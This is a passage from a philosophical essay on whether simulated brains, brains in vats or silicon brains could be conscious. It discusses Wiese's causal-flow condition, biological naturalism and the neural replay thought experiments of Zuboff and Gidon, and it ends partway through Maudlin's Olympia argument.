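Wiese assumes that consciousness helps animals survive. If so, the physical processes behind it are among those that keep surprisal low, and the computational description of a conscious animal will include the computations that go with consciousness. He derives four conditions that conscious organisms meet and most current computers don't, even if they run the same computations.

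- Implementation: the system's particular hardware strongly constrains its computations.
- Energy: the system uses relatively little energy to compute.
- Causal flow: the physical parts that carry out the computation affect one another in the same pattern as the states in the computational description.
- Existence: the system continues to exist partly because of the computations it performs.

Wiese illustrates the implementation condition with a chord. The sound of a chord played on a piano or guitar depends heavily on the instrument, but with a software synthesiser it depends much less on the machine. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton calls computation that depends on one particular piece of hardware "mortal", because it dies with the hardware. Copying the connection strengths from one person's brain into another's would not work, because the two brains are wired differently.

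Wiese doesn't think an artificial system has to meet this condition to be conscious. Animals with very different bodies are probably conscious, so any constraint the body puts on consciousness must be very general. Ordinary computers would meet a weak enough version of the condition, since their design limits what they can compute in a reasonable time. He also rejects the energy condition. Efficiency is an evolutionary advantage, which explains why animals have it, but that is no reason to think an inefficient machine couldn't be conscious.

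Wiese and Friston illustrate the existence condition with a digital assistant, which would continue to exist even if it answered every question with nonsense, whereas an animal that got its computations badly wrong would die. Some people think only a being with something at stake can be conscious, which is close to the claim in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. Wiese thinks the existence condition may be too strong. It would rule out, for example, the possibility that we are living in a simulation. He thinks it needs a further argument, which he doesn't try to give.

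The existence condition could also exclude some brains in vats. If technicians and a mains-powered pump keep a brain alive whatever it computes, its survival depends on its computations only slightly more than the assistant's does. A vat like Cosmelli and Thompson's, in which the brain helps regulate its own supply, would avoid the problem. But anyone who thinks a brain with cruder life support could be conscious has a reason to reject the existence condition.

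That leaves causal flow, which Wiese considers a plausible requirement for artificial consciousness. A system can meet this requirement without being alive, and the requirement puts the vat brain in the same category as the embodied one.

### How a stored-program computer fails the causal-flow condition

When you look at a lamp, light changes cells in your eye, and those cells change neurons further in. The neurons may then make your eyes move, which changes the light that reaches your eyes. In the computational description, boundary states change internal states, which then change the boundary states. The physical parts affect each other in the same way, because the eye acts on the same neurons whose activity carries the estimate.

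A computer simulating all this stores separate sets of numbers for the lamp, the eye and its muscles, and the neurons. As Neuroscience News' *Consciousness in AI* explains, data in a conventional computer always has to pass through the central processor, so the numbers for the eye never act directly on those for the neurons. Even numbers stored in the processor's own memory interact only through other parts of the processor.

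An influence can be indirect in a brain too, since the lamp affects your neurons only through your eyes. But the computational description includes the eyes between the lamp and the neurons, whereas it leaves out the processor, which comes between every pair of states.

A critic might say that neurons also need an intermediary, such as the chemical that carries a signal from one to the next. Wiese could answer that this chemical belongs to a particular connection, whereas the processor handles all of them. That difference is real, but it makes the condition less exact. Wiese requires the machine's causal interactions to "sufficiently mirror" the brain's, but he doesn't say how much is sufficient.

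Wiese and Friston consider another objection, that the computer seems to have the required structure. Some of its physical states must carry the simulated brain's estimates of its world, and if we call those the computer's internal states, they will have a boundary of their own. Wiese and Friston reply that a system's boundary depends on how the whole system behaves over time. The computer can simulate a person, a bat or a storm, and its own boundary won't change to match the boundary of whatever it simulates.

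This works if the hardware is the right level of description. Someone who thinks the program's states are real parts of the machine, as Kanai and Ma suggest they could be, will say the relevant boundary changes when a new program starts. So Wiese's condition doesn't avoid the disagreement about which level is right, although it doesn't need integrated information theory's rule for choosing one.

The condition doesn't favour living tissue over silicon. Wiese notes that computers that process data in memory can have more direct causal interactions. A brain made of living neurons could also fail to meet the condition. *Minds and Material Composition* describes neurons that no longer affect one another. They fire in the same pattern as before, but only because a central computer sends each of them the right signals.

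### The amputation test

In 1976 the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker used the term "paradigmatic embodiment" for the condition of an ordinary human or other animal. Wiese thinks a conscious system must either be embodied in this way or be a limiting case of something that is. He takes the idea of a limiting case from Block, who described a brain in a vat as the limiting case of an amputee. Someone who loses an arm is still a person, and you can imagine the losses continuing until only the brain is left.

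The test is whether you could reverse the amputation by putting the physical thing that does the brain's work into a body without changing the thing's internal structure. The body could be robotic. The table applies this test and the causal-flow condition to five cases.

| | Could you move it into a body unchanged? | Do its neurons, or their replacements, act directly on one another? |
|---|---|---|
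| Brain in a vat | Yes | Yes |
| Brain of silicon neurons | Yes | Yes |
| One small processor per neuron, wired like a brain | Yes | Yes, though not the stored numbers inside each processor |
| Brain program on one computer, simulated world on another | Yes, by moving the whole computer | No |
| Brain and world simulated on one computer | No | No |

In the third case, each processor is a tiny stored-program computer. If the neuron is the right level of detail, this brain passes, because each processor sends its signals directly to its neighbours. If what happens inside a neuron also matters, it fails, because the numbers representing the parts of a neuron interact only through that neuron's processor.

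An isolated brain can pass as well. Wiese and Friston say that a real artificial island of awareness would have to be able to go on working if someone connected it to physical sensors and limbs. Their framework might seem unsuited to a brain with no input, since they developed it for systems that sense and act. They reply by treating such a brain like a dreaming one, using another way of writing free energy:

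F = complexity − accuracy

Accuracy is how well the brain's estimates account for sensory input, and complexity is how far the brain has to depart from its prior expectations to reach those estimates. A brain with no input can't improve its accuracy, but it can still lower F by simplifying its model of the world, as they think happens in sleep. They also expect a good model of a complicated world to remain fairly complex while the brain is cut off, so they see no conflict with the evidence that conscious brains have complex activity.

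It is odd, though, for an isolated brain's present consciousness to depend on whether it could cope with being reconnected. After a year of isolation, its sensory areas might have changed so much that it could no longer make sense of signals from an eye, yet it might still be dreaming. The requirement makes more sense as a way to tell a real isolated brain from a simulated one than as an account of what makes a brain conscious.

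### When the test and the condition disagree

The fourth row of the table is a problem for Wiese. He applies the amputation test to a computer that simulates both a brain and its sensory signals. But engineers could simulate the brain on one computer and the world on another, and connect the two with a cable. To give the simulated brain a body, they would unplug the cable and connect the first computer to a robot. Nothing inside the first computer would have to change, so it would pass the amputation test. It would still fail the causal-flow condition, because its simulated neurons would interact only through the processor.

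If consciousness depends on passing the amputation test, a simulated brain could be conscious when it had a computer to itself but not when it shared one with its simulated surroundings. That is hard to believe, since the processor would do the same calculations for the brain in both cases. If consciousness depends on causal flow instead, neither simulation is conscious, but failing the amputation test can't be the reason, because one of them passes it.

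Even with a single computer, the engineers could put the whole machine in a robot and replace the simulated world with signals from cameras. The simulated brain's numbers could stay in the same memory, and the same processor could keep updating them. Wiese could say that this doesn't count because the engineers have changed the program without separating the brain from the rest of the machine. But he would have to explain why that kind of separation matters to experience.

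### Why not just move the software?

Wiese considers a simpler objection, that moving the software should be enough. He imagines a character in a virtual world who uploads itself to a robot and then moves around our world as easily as it did its own, as in Ted Chiang's story *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*. If the robot counts as an embodied individual, the character seems to have gone from a simulated life to an embodied one, much as a vat brain would if surgeons gave it a body.

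Wiese replies that the character leaves its original hardware behind. When Neo, the hero of *The Matrix*, leaves the simulated world, the same nervous system underlies his experience before and after. This is also true of all the conscious beings we know of, and Wiese thinks this difference between them and the character might matter. He admits he has no "knock-down argument" and expects the debate to continue.

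Wiese is right to be cautious. Leaving your hardware behind might affect whether you are the same individual afterwards, but it doesn't show that you weren't conscious before. If someone copied the organisation of your brain into a new living brain and destroyed the old one, people would disagree about whether you had survived, but nobody would conclude that the old brain had never been conscious. Wiese needs a reason to think the original hardware lacked consciousness, and the character's ability to leave it isn't one.

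### Consciousness and the observer's point of view

Wiese's other argument begins with Searle's point that a simulated storm makes nobody wet. Chalmers credits Douglas Hofstadter with the reply that the storm is real for someone inside the simulation, though not for someone outside it. Wiese objects that consciousness can't depend on perspective in this way. If a simulated person is in pain, the pain is there whether we observe that person from inside or outside the simulation. He therefore suggests asking whether the simulated person could interact with our world in the same way as with the simulated world, and he uses the amputation test to decide.

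Wiese is right that consciousness doesn't depend on who is looking, and this is a good reason not to apply Hofstadter's reply to minds. But a functionalist can agree and say that the simulated person is conscious from every point of view. Wiese says that when two simulated characters play chess, there really is a game of chess, and that we could join in through a suitable interface. If consciousness is like chess in this respect, it doesn't depend on the observer and can exist in a simulation.

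The argument rules out saying that a simulated person is conscious only from the inside, but it leaves open whether that person is conscious. To reach the amputation test, Wiese also needs the claim that a conscious being's physical basis must be able to enter our world intact, which functionalists deny.

### A cause of consciousness or a difference in engineering

Wiese has identified a real difference between a vat brain and a program running on an ordinary computer, but he hasn't shown that the difference affects experience. Engineers separate memory from processing partly so that they can run the same software on many machines. Brains and computers also differ on the implementation and energy conditions, but Wiese rejects both as requirements for consciousness. He treats causal flow differently mainly because of the amputation test and the argument about observers, and neither gives much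 support for doing so.

Wiese adds that if ordinary computers can be conscious, it is hard not to accept that many strange implementations can be too. One example is Chalmers's single worker with a huge pile of notes. The worker comes between every pair of marks on the paper, just as a processor comes between stored numbers, so the causal-flow condition rules out both systems. This is an advantage for anyone who finds it incredible that the notes could have experiences. But that reaction may have more to do with how slow and unfamiliar the system is than with its causal flow.

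The causal-flow condition also has a problem. *What Is a Mind?* describes an imaginary gadget that replaces someone's visual cortex and has the same inputs and outputs. If the gadget were a small stored-program computer, it would fail the condition. A supporter of the condition might therefore have to say, like Chalmers's opponents, that the person's vision had changed or disappeared without their noticing.

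There are also many designs between one processor per neuron and one processor for the whole brain. A machine might have a million processors, each simulating thousands of neurons. Some simulated neurons would then affect each other through a shared processor, and others through a direct wire between processors. As engineers reduced the number of processors, the machine would match the brain's causal flow less closely. Wiese's condition doesn't specify how many would be too few, or whether experience would fade gradually or stop suddenly. To answer that, he would need a theory of why experience depends on causal flow, which the free energy principle doesn't supply.

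## Views that tie consciousness to living tissue or physical fields

Integrated information theory and Wiese's causal-flow condition both allow that a brain of silicon neurons could be conscious. Biological naturalists think that being alive matters too. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth defines biological naturalism as the view that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. A simulated brain fails this requirement. A brain in a vat is harder to classify, because its cells are alive but it no longer has a body to keep alive.

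### Searle and the causal powers of the brain

Searle, who introduced the term, thought of consciousness as a biological process like digestion or photosynthesis. Neurons cause it, and it is a feature of the brain as a whole rather than of any single neuron. He allowed that a machine could be conscious, but only if it matched the brain's power to produce consciousness. He argued that running the right program couldn't give a machine that power, because very different materials can run the same program, and not all of them have the causal powers of neurons. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *AI and Consciousness*, points out that Searle limited his doubts to computers of the standard twentieth-century kind.

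If Searle is right, a brain in a vat should be conscious as long as its neurons keep working as before, whereas a simulation would only model what neurons do. His view is harder to apply to a brain of silicon neurons, because he left it to neuroscience to find out which of the brain's powers matter. Until someone does, his requirement that a conscious system have the power to produce consciousness is almost impossible to deny but of little use for deciding which systems are conscious.

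### Why Seth thinks brains have no separate software

Seth tries to fill this gap by contrasting brains with computers. Engineers build computers so that a programmer can ignore what the transistors are doing, but Seth finds no such division between software and hardware in a brain. Chemicals diffusing through the brain change the activity of neurons, that activity changes the connections between them, and each neuron also has to keep itself alive.

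One of Seth's examples, which he takes from Cao, is nitric oxide. Neurons use it as a signal, but it passes freely through cell membranes instead of travelling along a particular connection. A silicon neuron would have to detect it in an impractically large number of places. Another example is spikes, the electrical pulses that most people regard as a neuron's messages. According to research he cites, some spikes help protect the neuron from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds. The signals a neuron sends to its neighbours may therefore depend partly on how it maintains its own chemistry.

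Cao argues that evolution, unlike a careful engineer, doesn't keep an organism's parts independent. Over millions of years, the brain's parts have come to rely on each other in so many ways that it may be impossible to change its material without changing its functions.

Seth adds that researchers can now measure how far one level of description is independent of the level below. A level is causally closed if intervening on the finer details gives you no more control over what happens at that level than intervening at the level itself. The software level of a properly working computer is closed by design. If the pattern of spikes in a brain were closed too, functionalists would have a good reason to ignore the chemistry. Seth expects that living things may partly or wholly lack this closure.

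These examples make it less likely that anyone could replace a neuron with a simple chip. They are a weaker objection to a simulation, which could include the nitric oxide and the oxygen compounds as extra variables. Seth accepts that any mechanism can be simulated, at least approximately, and that he hasn't disproved functionalism. But he argues that a simulation is guaranteed to be conscious only if computation is enough for consciousness, and he thinks people assume computation is enough mainly because they are used to comparing brains with computers.

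### From regulating a body to having feelings

Seth's positive argument starts from predictive processing, a group of theories on which the brain perceives by guessing what is causing its sensory signals and correcting the guess when the signals don't fit. The brain also makes predictions about the inside of the body, but these serve mainly to control it. Your blood pressure rises briefly when you stand up, for example, which prevents you from fainting. A prediction can serve as a target because the brain can act on the body to make it come true.

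Seth uses this to explain why emotions feel different from sights. Visual experience presents objects laid out in space because visual predictions are about what is there. Emotions feel good or bad because the predictions behind them are about keeping the body healthy. He suggests that all other experience might rest on a shapeless feeling of being alive.

Regulation continues below the level of organs. A living cell constantly rebuilds its own parts and maintains the boundary between itself and its surroundings, a process biologists call autopoiesis, or self-production. Seth uses the free energy principle to connect this process with perception. He suggests that the free energy a cell minimises in its metabolism may be, in some physical sense, the same as the free energy a brain minimises in perception.

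This is the least secure step, and Seth acknowledges that people disagree about what the equivalence means. According to Landauer's principle, one of the results he relies on, erasing a bit of information requires a minimum amount of energy. This ties inference to energy, but the principle applies to computers as well as brains, so it can't explain why only living things would be conscious.

Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes Seth's biological naturalism but thinks he shouldn't base it on prediction. He gives the example of a male funnel-web spider, which can spend years ambushing prey from its den. Staying there would spare it some surprises, but it has to leave to mate because no female will come to it. Seth had answered a similar objection by saying that organisms must let some things change so that others can stay the same. Godfrey-Smith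 replies that reproduction isn't a matter of keeping anything the same. He also mentions corals, which release their eggs and sperm into the sea. Whether they do this at the right moment doesn't affect what they sense later.

These cases count against the claim that everything an organism does serves to reduce surprise, but not against the narrower claim that emotions come from predictions used to control the body. Seth still needs something like the broader claim to connect the chemistry of single cells to experience. Without it, his theory of bodily feeling doesn't obviously require metabolism.

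In another commentary, *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. Seth himself says a robot with real energy needs could regulate itself in some of the ways animals do, although it wouldn't rebuild its own parts. According to *Diverse Intelligence*, a preprint that also responds to Seth, hybrids of evolved and engineered materials make it very unlikely that we can set convincing limits on what consciousness could be made of.

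### Living tissue and living organisms

Seth links consciousness both to the chemistry of living cells and to the regulation of a living body. Ordinary animals have both, but a brain in a vat has living cells and no body to regulate.

A brain in a vat could be conscious if consciousness needs only living tissue. Its neurons still take in sugar and oxygen, repair their membranes and fire partly to protect themselves. It probably doesn't qualify if consciousness needs a living organism. A computer could send it realistic signals from a heart that no longer exists, and the brain would go on predicting heartbeats and sending out corrections. But its mistakes wouldn't harm it, so it would fail Wiese's existence condition unless the vat was good enough for enactivists to count it as a new body.

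The verdicts are reversed for a brain of silicon neurons in an ordinary living body. The brain contains no living tissue, but it helps keep an organism alive. Someone who thinks metabolism in the brain matters should say this person isn't conscious, while someone who thinks the important thing is having a life to look after has some reason to say that they are.

Seth doesn't decide between these versions. He thinks embodiment is probably very important and perhaps necessary, because his argument starts from the need to stay alive. But he says consciousness could be a biological property that doesn't require a body, and suggests as a test case cerebral organoids, which are small pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells, usually without a body. The argument for consciousness is stronger for a brain taken from an adult than for an organoid, since the adult brain spent years regulating a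 body and still has the circuits for doing so.

Suppose surgeons moved a brain into a vat without changing how any neuron behaved. On the organism version, consciousness consists partly in having a body to keep alive, so the person would stop having experiences at that moment. This is hard to believe. It is easier to say that regulating a body shaped the brain's experiences and that the brain can have them for a while without the body. But then consciousness in the vat depends on the brain's tissue, whereas Seth's best explanation of feeling was about the body.

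The organism version may also allow for conscious machines. Schwitzgebel describes a solar-powered robot that looks for energy, replaces its defective parts with new ones that it makes or orders, and perhaps builds copies of itself. It doesn't produce its own parts chemically, as a cell does, but Schwitzgebel thinks it meets the minimum criteria for autopoiesis. If so, a simulated brain that controlled such a robot would have something at stake, and a defender of the organism version would need another reason to deny that the simulated brain was conscious. Seth doesn't think consciousness requires carbon, so his answer would depend on whether this robot counts as alive.

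### Godfrey-Smith on large-scale electrical patterns

In his 2023 talk, Godfrey-Smith offers a biological view that depends less on life as such. He points out that nervous systems combine two kinds of activity. Individual neurons signal to one another across synapses, as in the networks that functionalists usually describe. Large areas of the brain also show electrical rhythms, the "brain waves" that doctors record from the scalp. These rhythms come largely from flows of charged particles across cell membranes that are too weak to make a neuron fire. He conjectures that experience depends on the combination of the two.

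Some of his evidence comes from fruit flies, which have about 200,000 neurons. In a 2020 experiment, Martyna Grabowska, Bruno van Swinderen and colleagues showed flies a large object and a small one that flickered at different rates. Each flicker produces a signal in the fly's brain, so the researchers could tell which object the brain was following. Flies usually prefer the larger object, but the researchers made the smaller one attractive by switching on a reward circuit in the brain. When they did, the brain's own faster rhythm, at 20 to 30 cycles per second, synchronized with the smaller object's flicker.

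This is evidence that the rhythms have something to do with attention in an animal very unlike us. It doesn't show that they are the basis of experience, since a fly might attend to things without experiencing them, and the rhythm might be a by-product of the processing that matters. Block has also objected to Godfrey-Smith that electric lights constantly expose us to flickers that might affect these rhythms, so if the rhythms mattered a lot to consciousness, we might expect to notice the effect. Godfrey-Smith calls this a good question but doesn't answer it.

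Godfrey-Smith thinks that to be conscious, an artificial system must actually have the brain's large-scale patterns of activity, or something physically like them. A simulated brain would only have numbers representing those patterns. He expects a system that has them would need new hardware, which might not have to be alive or made of the same materials as a brain. A brain in a vat keeps both its synapses and its rhythms.

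He also thinks consciousness involves having a point of view, which animals get from sensing, acting and the processing that links the two. A connected vat brain still senses and acts, if only in a simulated world, while an isolated one has the processing without the senses and actions it evolved to link. Godfrey-Smith says the relation between the two parts of his view is uncertain, so it isn't clear whether he should expect an isolated brain to be conscious. He calls organoids "a different matter" from computers, which suggests he thinks neural tissue without a body might be conscious.

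### McFadden's electromagnetic field theory

The biologist Johnjoe McFadden goes further and identifies consciousness with information in the brain's electromagnetic field. Each neuron that fires disturbs the field around it. These disturbances add up when neurons fire together and tend to cancel out when they fire out of step. McFadden argues that his theory explains why experience is unified. Information about a colour and a shape is spread over many separate neurons, but the field combines their effects in the same region of space. He thinks the field also affects neurons that are close to firing, so consciousness can influence what we do.

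On this theory, a simulated brain would not have the original's experience even if the program calculated the brain's field perfectly. The computer's own electromagnetic field would come from currents in its circuits and have a quite different pattern. A brain in a vat would keep its field as long as its neurons kept firing in the usual way. Silicon neurons could together be conscious without being alive, but only if they produced the right field as well as the right signals.

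The argument from unity has the same weakness as the corresponding step in integrated information theory, since a unified experience may not need a unified physical basis. McFadden also has to explain why the fields of everyday electrical equipment have no obvious effect on our experience. He could say that inside the skull they are too weak or too uniform to disturb the pattern of the brain's own field. Even if the brain's field does influence neurons, that might show only that neurons affect each other partly through the field.

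The biochemist Nick Lane connects fields with metabolism. Seth reports that Lane thinks the voltage a living cell maintains across its membrane gives it a single reading of how it is doing. Lane thinks mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, play the main role in animals, and that their strong electromagnetic fields may influence when neurons fire. He proposes that anaesthetics work by disrupting the mitochondrial processes that generate these fields, which experimenters can investigate. If Lane is right, a brain in a vat has what it needs for consciousness while its mitochondria are working, and a brain made of ordinary chips does not.

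The table sets out whether a brain could be conscious on each view, assuming that its activity is otherwise normal.

| | Brain in a vat | Silicon neurons in a living body | Simulation on an ordinary computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searle's causal powers | Yes | Unknown until we know which powers matter | No |
| Living tissue required | Yes | No | No |
| Living organism required | Only if the vat counts as a body | Perhaps | Not unless it controls something alive |
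| Godfrey-Smith's electrical patterns | Yes, though less clear if isolated | Only if the chips also produce such patterns | No |
| McFadden's field | Yes | Only if the chips also produce the right field | No |

### Whether these views explain why the material matters

The main objection to all these views is that pointing to one of the many differences between brains and computers doesn't show that experience depends on it. Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, give the example of continuous change. Voltages in a brain vary smoothly, while a digital computer stores numbers to a limited precision, so a simulation of a chaotic system soon departs from the original. The atmosphere is chaotic too, yet computers can still simulate how hurricanes form and how large they grow. A simulated brain might likewise drift from the original and still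 have whatever matters to consciousness.

They think a biological naturalist has to choose. One option is to say that living tissue lets brains process information in ways that nothing else can. That claim is testable, but its defenders must show that some feature is both unique to living things and important to consciousness. For example, experimenters have linked consciousness to the way a neuron's branches combine their inputs, but nobody has shown that a machine couldn't combine inputs the same way.

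The other option is that tissue matters even if a machine could process information in the same way. Klatzmann and Doerig accept that this could be true, but they think no experiment could support it, for much the same reason as in the unfolding argument. As with that argument, the lack of a test doesn't favour functionalism.

A biological naturalist can respond by explaining what a feature of the tissue contributes to experience. Godfrey-Smith uses this standard to criticise Block's suggestion that consciousness may depend on electrical signals turning into chemical ones and back. He thinks that almost any complex nervous system would end up working this way, because purely chemical signalling is slow and a purely electrical brain would have trouble rewiring itself as it learned. That explains why brains have the feature without explaining what it has to do with experience.

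He thinks his own proposal does better. Your experience at any moment combines what you are attending to, a background, the feel of your body, your mood and how tired you are into one overall impression. A pattern that extends across the brain would naturally respond to all of these at once. Seth hopes for many explanations of this kind. He compares consciousness to life, which seemed to need a special vital force until biologists had explained enough of what living things do.

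These are the best explanations the views offer, and Seth's account of why emotions feel good or bad is the most convincing. But each assumes that there is some experience and explains why it has a certain character by describing what a process does. On these accounts, emotions feel good or bad because they help to control something, and experience forms a whole because everything affects a common state. A functionalist can accept both explanations and ask why another material couldn't do the same. Seth partly accepts this. He says "so be it" if metabolism turns out to be a matter of how smaller parts are organised, since life would still matter. That reply keeps the link with life, but it no longer gives a reason to think that the material matters apart from what it does.

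In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel (2026) separates the views in a similar way. Some biological naturalists think that ordinary computers will never match the general abilities of a conscious animal. If frogs are conscious, this claim must apply even to them, and Schwitzgebel thinks computers may well match a frog's abilities. Others think that a machine could match all of an animal's abilities and still lack experience. Only this second view counts against consciousness in a working simulation of a human brain, which would have human abilities by definition. Its defenders must say that consciousness makes no difference to whether a creature can learn, plan, talk or cooperate. Schwitzgebel doesn't rule this out, but he thinks they have the burden of proof.

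Dung argues in *Consciousness without biology* that if we lived among silicon beings who behaved exactly like people and had minds organised in broadly the same way, their consciousness would seem self-evident to us. Since we can predict this, he thinks we should already lean towards believing that such beings could be conscious. Seth would not be persuaded, since he compares the impression that a machine is conscious to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length still look unequal after you have measured them. Even a strong feeling that the silicon beings were conscious would be weak evidence unless we had some reason to think it reliable.

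In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel finds the arguments on both sides inconclusive. He thinks the gradual replacement argument doesn't show that material is irrelevant, partly for Cao's reasons. He also thinks the claim that consciousness requires autopoiesis is speculative, because its defenders hardly discuss why something that didn't produce itself couldn't be conscious. The best evidence for the claim is that every system we know to be conscious is alive, but all those systems also have neurons.

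Schwitzgebel doubts that neurons like ours are necessary for consciousness. The observable universe contains about a trillion galaxies, and intelligent life has probably evolved in some of them from different materials. He imagines creatures that think using hydraulics or light in fine tubes, and that talk and build spaceships as we might. He argues that it would be a remarkable coincidence if only creatures with our kind of neurons were conscious.

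This is a good argument against requiring the exact chemistry of human brains. It is a weaker argument that simulated brains could be conscious, as Schwitzgebel recognises, because his aliens are alive and their parts presumably act on one another directly. But a biological naturalist who accepts that the aliens are conscious can no longer say that consciousness requires neurons, and has to find something else that hydraulic tissue and human brains share but computers lack. Self-maintenance is the obvious candidate, which again raises the question of whether a brain in a vat maintains itself well enough to qualify.

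## Whether the same activity with different causes would still be conscious

On the brain-only view, the same neural activity always gives the same experience. Neurons in an ordinary brain fire in a certain pattern because they cause one another to fire. But an experimenter could in principle trigger each neuron separately, so that the same living cells fired in the same pattern without affecting one another. The experience would stay the same if it depends only on which neurons fire and when, but it might disappear if neurons also have to cause one another's activity.

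### Zuboff's scattered brain

In *The Story of a Brain* (1981), the philosopher Arnold Zuboff imagines a young man whose body is rotting away. His scientist friends keep his brain in a bath and use electrodes to produce the patterns of firing that go with pleasant experiences, such as looking into a frozen pond. They disagree about whether the firing causes the experience or is the experience, but they all think the right firing is enough for him to have it.

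One night a drunken watchman falls against the bath, and his arm splits the brain into its two hemispheres. To carry on, the friends devise plans that remove one feature of an ordinary brain after another.

1. They plan to run wires between the cut neurons. The hemispheres would no longer touch, but signals could still cross.
2. Someone points out that signals would take slightly longer to travel along the wires, which would spoil the timing. Radio has the same problem. So they fit each hemisphere with a cartridge, programmed in advance to deliver the signals that the other hemisphere would have sent. Neither hemisphere now affects the other.
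3. They then see no reason to run both hemispheres at once. One laboratory can run its half of an experience on one day, and another laboratory can run the other half on another day.
4. They keep dividing the brain so that more people can take part. Ten centuries later, each neuron has its own bath, its own attendant and a cartridge that makes it fire on schedule. By this time people have gone back to keeping the original order and timing of the firings, without much thought about why.

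Cassander, a worried colleague, asks whether closeness might be essential to an experience and not just the usual way of producing one, and later asks the same about causal connection. The others answer that the hemispheres couldn't know the difference. They add that the brain would report the same experiences as before if someone connected it to a mouth.

The project ends when two attendants, both called Spoilar, take this reasoning further. The first notices that people replace worn-out neurons with others of the same type. If neither the particular neuron nor its position matters, one neuron could stand in for all others of its type. If order and timing don't matter either, each type would need to fire only once to produce every possible experience. The second Spoilar keeps the timing requirement and reaches a similar result. The attendants' own heads contain billions of neurons, with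 perhaps millions of each type firing at any moment. If the neurons in a pattern need not be near one another or affect one another, the pattern for any experience already occurs in those heads, and the baths are unnecessary.

This also undermines the attendants' reasons for believing in brains. Their evidence about neurons comes from their own experiences, but those experiences would occur wherever enough neurons happened to be firing, whatever the rest of the world was like. Zuboff concludes that Cassander must be at least partly right, because otherwise the theory destroys its own evidence.

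The friends are right that a neuron can't register where its input came from, but this supports their conclusion less than they think. A neuron in an ordinary brain doesn't register what the rest of the brain is doing either, yet the whole brain is conscious. So whether a change affects any single neuron doesn't reliably show whether it affects experience.

### Recording a brain and playing it back

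Zuboff's story leaves the technology vague. The neuroscientists Gidon, Aru and Larkum retell it in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?* (2022), using extensions of existing laboratory methods. A participant sees a green light and presses a button to report it, while equipment records every electrical pulse in every neuron of her brain. The experimenters then force the same pulses on the same neurons.

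They do this with a voltage clamp, which holds a neuron's voltage at whatever value the experimenter chooses and overrides all its other inputs. Researchers did this decades ago with a squid nerve cell, and the next cell responded almost exactly as it had to the natural signal. Doing it for a whole human brain is far out of reach, because a brain has billions of neurons and the largest electrode array had 65,536 channels when they wrote.

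During the replay the participant presses the button again, because the clamps make her motor neurons fire. Each neuron still receives signals from its neighbours, but they have no effect on when it fires. Gidon and colleagues ask whether she sees green. They then disconnect the neurons in stages. First they use light to block the receptors at every synapse. Then they cut out the visual cortex, move it away and keep cutting until every neuron is separate. The firing stays exactly the same throughout, because the clamps already control every neuron.

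| What the experimenters do | Cost of saying that the experience is gone | Cost of saying that it remains |
|---|---|---|
| Force the recorded firing on every neuron | The same firing can occur with or without the experience | Neurons don't need to affect one another |
| Also block every synapse | Synapses matter even when they have no influence on the firing | Neurons don't need working connections |
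| Also cut around the visual cortex but leave it in place | A surgical cut matters although blocking every synapse didn't | A brain doesn't need to be in one piece |
| Move the visual cortex away, then separate all the neurons | Distance matters, so the size of a brain might affect its consciousness | Neurons scattered across the world can share an experience |

The same argument applies if experience depends on something other than electrical pulses, such as calcium levels or the activity of glial cells. The experimenters would record and replay that too.

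It seems best to stop at the first row and accept that identical firing can occur without experience. The evidence from neuroscience doesn't count against this, although neuroscientists usually look for the basis of consciousness in patterns of firing. All of that evidence comes from brains in which most of the firing results from other neurons' firing. Even when a surgeon stimulates a patient's brain, the electrode drives a small area and the rest responds in its own way. The evidence therefore fits the view that neurons have to drive one another as well as it fits the view that firing is enough. The button press doesn't help decide between these views either, because the experimenters would have made her press it whatever she was experiencing.

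Gidon and colleagues compare the brain with other organs. If you recorded the activity of every muscle cell in a heart and forced it on the same cells, the heart would still pump blood, and a stomach treated the same way would still digest food. They ask why a brain should be any different. One answer is that pumping is moving blood, so it doesn't matter what makes the muscle contract, but other processes depend on how their parts affect one another. If two people in separate rooms read out prepared lines at the right moments, a listener may hear what sounds like a conversation, but neither person is answering the other. The heart and the stomach therefore can't settle whether the brain would still be conscious, though this example doesn't show that experience is like a conversation.

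### What the theories say about the replay

Integrated information theory implies that the participant loses consciousness as soon as the clamps start controlling her neurons. Her brain's Φ collapses because no clamped neuron can affect another. Blocking the synapses afterwards makes no further difference.

Functionalists should also deny that the replay would be conscious, although Gidon and colleagues are less sure. They point out that the replay would exactly reproduce the pattern of widespread activity that global neuronal workspace theory requires. But no information spreads between areas during the replay. Neurons in one area fire after those in another because the replay follows the recorded order. If functionalism is about what the parts of a system do, including how each responds to its inputs, a clamped neuron no longer plays its functional role. Theories that link consciousness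 to feedback between areas of the cortex should rule out the replay too. Their defenders can accept that it would be conscious only if they think feedback matters just because it makes certain neurons fire.

Searle's view doesn't settle the question, because he didn't say which of the brain's causal powers matter. Gidon and colleagues expect that, if electromagnetic field theories are right, consciousness would survive until the surgeons move the tissue, which would change the shape of the field. But consciousness might be lost sooner, because much of the brain's field comes from currents that flow when synapses are active, and the experimenters would stop those currents by blocking the receptors.

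A partial version of the replay might one day be possible. Electrodes in the visual cortex already give some blind people visual experiences, including colours. If experience requires neurons to affect one another, adding electrodes would at some point reduce the experience instead of improving it. Replay probably could not settle whether experience depends on activity or on cause and effect, although Gidon and colleagues describe it as a decisive test. If the electrodes reproduced the normal firing of the visual cortex perfectly, the rest of the brain would get its usual signals, and the patient would report seeing clearly whichever view was correct.

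### Olympia

Anyone who denies that the replay is conscious has to say what it lacks. One answer is that a conscious system must be able to respond correctly if things go differently, which a clamped brain can't do. Chalmers used the same requirement to avoid the conclusion that rocks run every program. The philosopher Tim Maudlin argues in *Computation and Consciousness* (1989) that this requirement creates problems.

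Suppose that running a certain program is enough to have a toothache, and that a machine called Klara runs it. Klara's memory is a row of water troughs, each either full or empty. The machine moves from trough to trough, checks whether each one is full, and fills it, empties it or leaves it alone according to the program. We record one run and rearrange the troughs so that Klara reaches them in order from left to right. If the run returns to a trough, we put a second trough further along and connect the two with a pipe.

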